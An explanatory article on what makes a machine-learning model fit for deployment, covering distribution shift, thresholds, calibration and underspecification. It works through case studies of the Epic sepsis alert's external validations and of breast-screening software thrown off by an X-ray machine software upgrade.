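# What makes a trained machine-learning model fit for deployment

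## From a test score to a working system

Deployment means putting a trained machine-learning model to work on real inputs, where its outputs affect people or actions. A hospital deploys a model when nurses start to receive its alerts, and a taxi company deploys one when a car carries passengers without a driver. Until then, developers know the model mainly through its scores on test data, and a good score can be a poor guide to how well the model will work in use. Real inputs may differ from the test data. The deployed version may be smaller and cheaper to run than the one that was tested. People may ignore the output or trust it too much. A failing model also rarely crashes. It keeps producing outputs that look normal, so someone has to look for the failure to find it.

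### Held-out testing

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the most common kind of training, developers collect examples with known answers, such as X-rays with the eventual diagnosis, and a program adjusts the parameters in small steps until the function's outputs come close to those answers. A model with enough parameters can do this by memorising the examples, so a low error on them is little evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore train on only some of the examples and measure the error on the rest.

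Developers usually split the data three ways. Google's *Datasets*, a page of the company's machine-learning course, describes a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set for the final check. Each time developers adjust the model in response to its score on the validation or test set, they fit it a little more closely to the peculiarities of that set, and the score becomes a weaker sign of how the model will do on new data. Test examples that duplicate training examples weaken it faster. In the course's example, a spam filter reaches 99% precision on the test set because many of the test emails are copies of training emails.

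A clean test score estimates how well a model performs on the source of its test data. Suppose that a source, such as one hospital in one year, produces inputs and correct answers according to some probability distribution. Nobody can directly compute the model's average error over everything the source could produce, but the average error on a random held-out sample estimates it. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 held-out cases right, its true accuracy on that source is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. This margin accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, so a larger sample from the same hospital would not show how well the model would do at a different one.

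*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the correct labels for cats and dogs swap overnight. A classifier that was perfect the day before is now wrong every time. Without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old, no learning method can guarantee anything.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

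Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when its inputs or conditions change. The textbook chapter classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may be given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks very different from the training photographs. The chapter also describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected blood from university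 students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but this would have been little help in telling sick older men from healthy ones, and the company had wasted a good deal of money.

In label shift, the frequency of each kind of case changes, but what each kind looks like stays the same. Flu causes the same fever and cough in July as in January, but a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have flu in January. A model that learned the summer frequencies will therefore understate the risk in winter. Differences between hospitals are usually more complicated. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the frequency of a disease's causes varies from place to place, and a disease with a different mix of causes may not look the same.

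The third kind, concept shift, is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. For example, the same fizzy drink is called a "soda" in one part of the United States and a "pop" in another. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives a hospital example. COVID-19 disrupted models that forecast the number of patients in hospital, because admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away.

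The distinction matters because the repairs differ. If only the inputs have changed, engineers can retrain with weights, multiplying the influence of each training example by the ratio

β(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that examples resembling the new data count for more. They need new inputs for this but no new answers. The method breaks down where the new data contain something that had no chance of appearing in the old, and the start-up had no healthy older men to weight up. If only the frequencies have changed, engineers can work out the new ones from the model's own outputs and its known error rates, provided that the model was reasonably accurate to begin with. A changed relation generally requires fresh answers and more training. So somebody first has to know which kind of shift has happened, and real shifts tend to come mixed.

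Deployment can also cause the shift. In another of the chapter's examples, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, though none has become more creditworthy.

### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

Many models produce a score or a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the output triggers an alert, a recall or a refusal. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the case of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015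 and 2019. This was an external validation, a test on data from a place or period not used to build the model. With the threshold at a 10% probability of cancer, the counts were as follows.

| | Cancer | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases (414 of 578, or 72%). At the time of the decision, nobody knows whether a case is a true one. The surgeon has only the flag, so the relevant measure is positive predictive value, which is calculated among flagged cases, rather than sensitivity or specificity, which are calculated among true cases and non-cases.

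The positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is. Nearly half of these women had cancer. If only 50 in 1,000 had it, the same model at the same threshold, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would flag about 48 of the cancers along with some 339 benign tumours, and the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 12%.

Lowering a threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how much harm each error does, and that no purely statistical rule can settle it. A 10% threshold implies that operating properly on a cancer does nine times as much good as an unnecessary major operation does harm. By that measure, the 20 missed cancers did as much harm as 180 unnecessary operations would have. Compared with giving every woman the major operation, the model spared 296 women with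 benign tumours, so it was worth using. Someone who considered a missed cancer much worse would reach the opposite conclusion, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

AUC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms) sums up performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for major surgery.

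Such a change would ruin calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. ADNEX did less well on calibration. The women had 23% more cancers than the model predicted, and it underestimated the risk across almost the whole range. A simple statistical correction brought the probabilities closer to the truth, but such a correction needs outcomes from the new population and cannot improve the ranking.

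Medical models often perform worse on outside data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC. AUC can understate the loss. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested chest X-ray models on one another's datasets and found that AUC fell much less than measures that reflect how many flags are correct. The models typically kept their sensitivity and lost specificity, which in a clinic would mean more false alarms at the same threshold. How much a model lost depended more on the pair of datasets than on the type of model.

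### Underspecification

Two models can have the same test score and still behave differently in use. The standard reference is a Google study by D'Amour and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). It defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can have learned different solutions, because the score measures only their performance on the test cases. Which model the developers get may depend on chance details of training.

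In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They scored almost the same on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on images deliberately degraded with faults such as pixelation and motion blur. On some of these tests, the copies' scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test. Larger models that had first trained on 300 million images showed the same pattern. A developer could not have used the standard scores to choose a copy for a camera that takes poor pictures.

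The medical experiments were closer to practice than the artificial test on corrupted images. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes models for detecting eye disease that were tested on a type of camera absent from training. Their results varied more from seed to seed than the standard test suggested. Models for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy but varied in a similar way between skin types. In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, chance differences in training affected how much the predictions relied on the patient's physiology and how much they relied on traces of the hospital's operations, which may differ at another hospital.

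These models are now old, and later work suggests the damage is smaller. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six searches for the best training settings for models that outline structures in medical images. In five of the six, the setting that scored best on validation data was not the best on at least one outside test set. However, the pattern weakened under a stricter criterion, and the searches did not show that choosing by validation score made results measurably worse. If two copies of one model can differ significantly because of their seeds, then a small lead for one model over another in a published comparison is weak evidence that it is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much stricter the standard for such claims should be. As a remedy, D'Amour and Heller propose writing down what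 the model must withstand in its intended setting and testing for that directly.

The test for a language model may leave out most of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that public benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group they work for, instead gave models work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to people. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

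### Compression, monitoring and human oversight

The deployed model often differs slightly from the one developers tested, for example because it has been compressed. Compression makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization), removing parts that seem to matter little (pruning), or training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" (distillation). The compressed model runs faster and costs less to run, but it usually loses some accuracy, and an average score can hide losses on rare cases or particular tasks.

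Monitoring is meant to catch failures after deployment, and it requires staff time and data collection and raises some false alarms. It is difficult mainly because the true answers arrive late or never. A lender, for example, learns of a default months after granting the loan. Engineers therefore often monitor the inputs instead, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, warn that changes in the inputs are only weakly related to actual losses of performance. A real change in customers' behaviour can also look like a broken data feed.

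Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop a model's output. It takes skilled people's time and slows decisions. It also protects less than it appears to if reviewers follow the model's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

Noticing a failure and being able to act on it are separate matters. An engineer may see that a model's alerts have doubled and have no authority to switch it off, while a doctor with every right to overrule the model sees one patient at a time and never learns of the pattern. Four questions therefore apply to any deployed system:

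1. What changed between the test and the use?
2. What did the developers or operators give up for speed or cost?
3. Who or what would notice a failure?
4. Who could act on it?

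## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it plays a part in about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors often cannot tell whether an infection will turn into sepsis. Hospitals keep each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders in an electronic record, so a program could monitor the record and warn staff early. Epic Systems' record software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company released a sepsis warning program, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

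### How the score becomes an alert

The first version is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model. It takes items x₁, x₂ and so on from the record, multiplies each by a weight fixed in training, and turns the sum into a probability:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The inputs included antibiotics that doctors had already ordered, and critics later objected to this choice.

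The model gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital sets the threshold at which an alert fires. Epic suggested a value from five to eight, and Michigan Medicine, the university's medical centre, chose six.

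The 6% threshold is low because of the stakes. By the reasoning that Van Calster and colleagues applied to ovarian tumours, it implies that a warning about a real case does about 16 times as much good (94 divided by 6) as a false alarm does harm. The design therefore accepted some false alarms, and the model had to find enough real cases to justify them.

### The Michigan validation

In 2021 a team that included Singh published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using patients at Michigan Medicine, which had contributed no data to the model's development. The team looked back at 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's information sheet.

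At the threshold of six, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The positive predictive value follows from these counts:

1. Sepsis cases with an alert: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
2. False alarms: 6,971 − 843 = 6,128
3. Positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The alarm detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

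Over the 319 days of the study, that averages about 22 newly flagged patients a day. Two or three of them had sepsis or later developed it, and about five other patients a day had sepsis without any alert. If, for illustration, a nurse needed ten minutes to check each flagged patient, nurses would spend nearly four hours a day on first alerts, or almost an hour and a half for each case found.

In the 12% figure, an alert counts as correct if sepsis appears at any later point in the stay, even days afterwards. If staff wanted to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, and looked again every time a score passed the threshold, they would have had to make 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Alert fatigue sets in when staff learn that most alerts are false and stop paying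 attention to them, which is roughly the reverse of automation bias.

Many of the 843 correct alerts were of little use because doctors had already started treatment. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. By that count, the hospital would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one who might have been treated sooner because of an alert.

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. A lower threshold does have that effect, but Michigan's threshold of six was within the range Epic recommended. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases at six and would have missed more at a higher threshold. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on it.

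Epic later gave the opposite defence in response to a study of five hospitals. The study compared the model with older rule-based scores, such as the SIRS criteria, which count abnormal signs like a fast pulse or a fever. TechTarget reported that Epic's model was more accurate than these scores at higher thresholds but gave its warnings later and missed more cases. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers do, and that a lower one would bring earlier alerts. A lower threshold would also bring more false alarms. When a model ranks patients as poorly as this one did at Michigan, no threshold avoids both late or missed warnings and excessive false alarms.

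### Label leakage

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases. Singh pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes don't reliably show who was ill. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

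The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis began. Epic had defined onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on that label learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and finding a case they overlook does not count as a success. Singh's complaint was that Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, not that it had made a mistake in its analysis.

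Another problem is label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a measurement of lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and perhaps antibiotics. These orders go into the record and may raise the score. The rise predicts sepsis well, but it only reflects what the doctor already suspected.

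To find out how much this mattered, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved that time earlier twice.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
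|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model looks impressive in the first row and useless in the last, though the software and the hospital are the same. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% in the whole group, so picking patients at random would have worked as well. That row covers the situation the alarm was meant for. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

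Leakage explains only part of the fall. The record also holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Between the second and third cut-offs, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so neither was useful at the third. If the comparison is fair, predicting earlier accounts for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC, and the rest is consistent with the model having relied on clinicians' suspicions.

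### Differences between hospitals

Michigan Medicine is a large academic centre with very sick patients, and the model did better at some other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in patients who are already very sick.

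*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later reported the figures for each hospital. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56. The two with the least, 4% and 4.8%, both had AUCs of 0.72. The link between sepsis rate and AUC was less consistent among the hospitals in between. One with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60.

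The number of alerts can also change within a hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, but raised alerts at very different rates for the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore have missed a change in alerts that was noticeable to its nurses.

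Patel and colleagues reviewed every Epic predictive tool that outsiders had tested, drawing on 22 studies at 34 sites with more than 2.3 million patients. No tool had an average AUC above 0.79. The sepsis model's pooled AUC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 was entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

The review's sepsis average of 0.65 is less well supported than its total of 922,754 patients suggests. It comes from three studies, all of the first version, and the nine-hospital study supplies 87% of the patients. The other two are the Michigan studies described above, whose dates overlap, so the review must have counted many hospital stays twice. The sites also differed so much that the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. The review is stronger evidence that results vary than that they average 0.65.

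Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, that the current sepsis model can adapt to each hospital, and that researchers had since validated it at four health systems. The first point is fair, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, and the old results are the relevant ones for them.

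### The locally trained version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. Its training label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines a suspected infection with measurably worse organ function. A hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

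For validation, Epic cites *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, after each had trained the new version locally and put it into use. The old version ran silently on the same patients for comparison. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems, and the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's flags were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. Staff using the new version would therefore check roughly half as many patients for each case found.

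The new version also did much better on the leakage test, which is the clearest sign that Epic fixed a real problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Even after local training, the model performed differently across hospital systems. To catch 60% of cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or raise many false alarms. Results were weaker at the two systems made up only of specialist referral hospitals, as they had been with the old version. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases occurred in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the study excluded them.

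Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, tested the new version before letting any clinician see its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 local encounters and ran it silently on 198,494 later ones. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting definition and 0.85 under the CDC's. At a threshold of nine, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. Clinicians would have had to check nearly nine flagged patients for each case, about as many as in the first Michigan study, where the old model caught only a third of cases.

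The AUC of 0.89 needs careful interpretation because 68% of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Many of these patients were never likely to have sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the leakage test and concluded that the model lost no significant accuracy when they counted only predictions made before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, that holds for predictions made before blood cultures and antibiotics. But the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, and lactate was the most common first step at Michigan. The fall is hard to interpret because a measure of how many flags were correct rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients.

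No leakage test can fully separate the model's contribution from the doctors' judgment here, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only when someone has ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed is not counted as a case, so a correct alert for that patient would be scored as a false alarm.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of counting matters. The researchers ran the new version silently, without local training, over 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. They first took one score per patient, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. With this method, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

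This method uses hindsight, since nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours will matter. It also ignores false alerts that a sepsis patient set off earlier in the stay. So Tuttle and colleagues checked, at each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Then they simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, and the mute then blocks the later, correct alert.

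The Tufts result also leaves the value of local training uncertain. The model scored 0.86 per patient without local training, which is within the range that Wong and colleagues found with it. However, the two studies used different hospitals and slightly different methods, and Wong and colleagues did not have a version without local training for comparison. Training on local data is a reasonable precaution, but neither study measured how much it helps.

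### Sepsis Watch outside Duke

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model built at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, seems to transfer better to other hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, compared with 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals that used the first version of Epic's model.

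Most of that contrast may come from differences between the patients rather than the models. Valan and colleagues studied emergency departments, where patients range from those with sprained ankles to those in septic shock, while the poor results for Epic's model came from patients already admitted. Epic's second version also does well in emergency departments. For individual predictions over the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 there, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients. The Summa study does show that a sepsis model can keep its accuracy when it moves from an academic centre to community emergency departments.

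At Duke, a team from several professions designed an emergency department workflow around the model. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven counted as high risk, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. A small team can work through a list of that length. Sendak and colleagues described the system's introduction in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, but gave no data on its clinical or economic effects. They also warned that alerts may prompt treatment of people who never develop sepsis, and that this treatment then enters the data for the next round of training.

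### Effects on patients

An accurate alert helps only if it arrives before the doctor has acted, somebody responds to it, and the response changes what happens to the patient. None of the accuracy studies above tested all three conditions. Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure deaths, and in the Mass General Brigham study no clinician saw the scores.

In 2021 Epic said that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss a 2023 before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model.

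They doubt the result because Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and an alert can change which patients receive the code. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of the patients die. With the alert in place, staff also notice and record 50 milder cases, of whom two die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, although the alert has saved nobody. In a before-and-after study, the effects of anything else that improved in the meantime are also attributed to the alert. Kamran and colleagues also cite some evidence against a benefit, a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used Epic's model.

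The evidence for sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system than without one (95% confidence interval, 9% to 29%). This average over many emergency department systems makes it plausible that a good alert helps patients, but it doesn't show that any particular product does.

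*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (*JAMIA*, 2025) examines a commercial sepsis model for children in use at two emergency departments. The abstract does not name the vendor. The departments introduced an alert that interrupted the nurse and led clinicians to call a team discussion. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alert was introduced. Their average wait for antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. The share of visits recorded as sepsis also rose from 0.28% to 0.34%, so some of the later cases may have been milder.

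## Breast-screening software when the X-ray equipment changes

The sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals partly because their patients differed, but breast-screening software can fail even when the women being screened and the software itself stay the same. The software analyzes mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, after the X-ray machine's own software has processed them. If the machine's manufacturer changes that processing to sharpen the images, every input to the screening software changes.

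In the United Kingdom, the National Health Service (NHS) offers women a mammogram every three years from about the age of 50 to 70. Two readers examine each mammogram, and in many services a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. For every 100 women screened, the readers recall about four or five for further tests, and fewer than one turns out to have cancer. Developers hope that software can take over some of the reading. A large Swedish trial has tested whether software helps radiologists find more cancers.

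### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women. NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, had screened them between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and, using Kheiron's preset threshold, recommends recall at 0.1117 or above. No clinician saw the scores, so they affected nobody's care.

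Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The researchers then set aside some of the data to choose a better threshold. Among the remaining 45,444 women, the preset threshold would have recalled 48.3%. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several makers' machines, including Hologic's, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic model that Grampian used.

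Kheiron first calculated a single new threshold for Grampian. When the researchers plotted the resulting recall rate month by month, it jumped on four of the five machines, at a different time on each. Using information stored with the images, they traced each jump to an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it.

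The staggered dates are good evidence that the upgrade was the cause, since a change in the women screened is unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade at each machine. The human readers had no difficulty with the upgrade. The first reader's specificity was 95.1% before it and 95.6% after.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table compares the results with the first human reader's. The 303 cancers are those that ordinary screening had found.

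| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged (of 303) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, one threshold per version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 | 10.7% |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or roughly 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. The 13% recall rate was still well above the 9% that UK standards allow after double reading, so Mia would still have needed human readers alongside it, as Kheiron recommends. The count of 303 cancers favours the human readers because it leaves out cancers that both of them missed. Mia would have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds.

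By contrast, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a larger evaluation apparently of the same program, had reported consistent performance across equipment in 275,900 mammograms. In a UK region with machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, specificity stayed between 89.2% and 89.9%. The two results are compatible if the model of machine and its software version matter more than the brand, since a test that includes every major manufacturer can still miss a version released the following year.

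### How a shift in scores changes the recalls

Suppose a program scores ten women, two of whom have cancer, and the threshold for recall is 0.30. The table gives the scores the same women would receive, in the same order, before and after an upgrade to the X-ray machine.

| | Eight women without cancer | Two women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.19, 0.22, 0.25, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.70 |
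| After | 0.15, 0.20, 0.21, 0.27, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.78 |

Before the upgrade, three women score above the recall threshold of 0.30, and two of them have cancer. Afterwards six do, so the recall rate doubles and the false alarms rise from one to four. The ranking hardly changes. If each woman who has cancer is paired with each woman who does not, the woman with cancer scores higher in all 16 pairs before the upgrade (an AUC of 1) and in 15 afterwards (an AUC of 0.94). Raising the threshold to 0.40 would bring back the original three recalls.

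Screening magnifies the effect of a small rise in scores because nearly all the women are healthy and score low. Many are just below the threshold, so the rise puts them above it.

Real data show the same pattern. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compared one program's results on machines from two manufacturers. The AUC was 0.93 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.92 on the other's, but at the same threshold the program detected 90.1% of cancers on the first and 81.8% on the second.

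### The UK multicentre study

The same model of X-ray machine later caused problems for another developer's program, Google's mammography software. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the software in two stages in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

In the first, retrospective stage, the team ran the program on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and compared it with the first human reader. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found between screens or at the next one. The program detected 54.1% of these cancers and the reader 43.7%. Both figures are low because some of the cancers were barely visible or not yet present at the original screen. For cancers found at that screen, the program's sensitivity was 91.3% and its AUC was 0.98.

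The program's specificity was 94.3%, against the reader's 95.2%, or about nine more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The study's margin for an acceptable loss was five percentage points. Kelly and colleagues call this margin stringent by the standards of earlier research, but a loss of that size would have roughly doubled the number of healthy women recalled.

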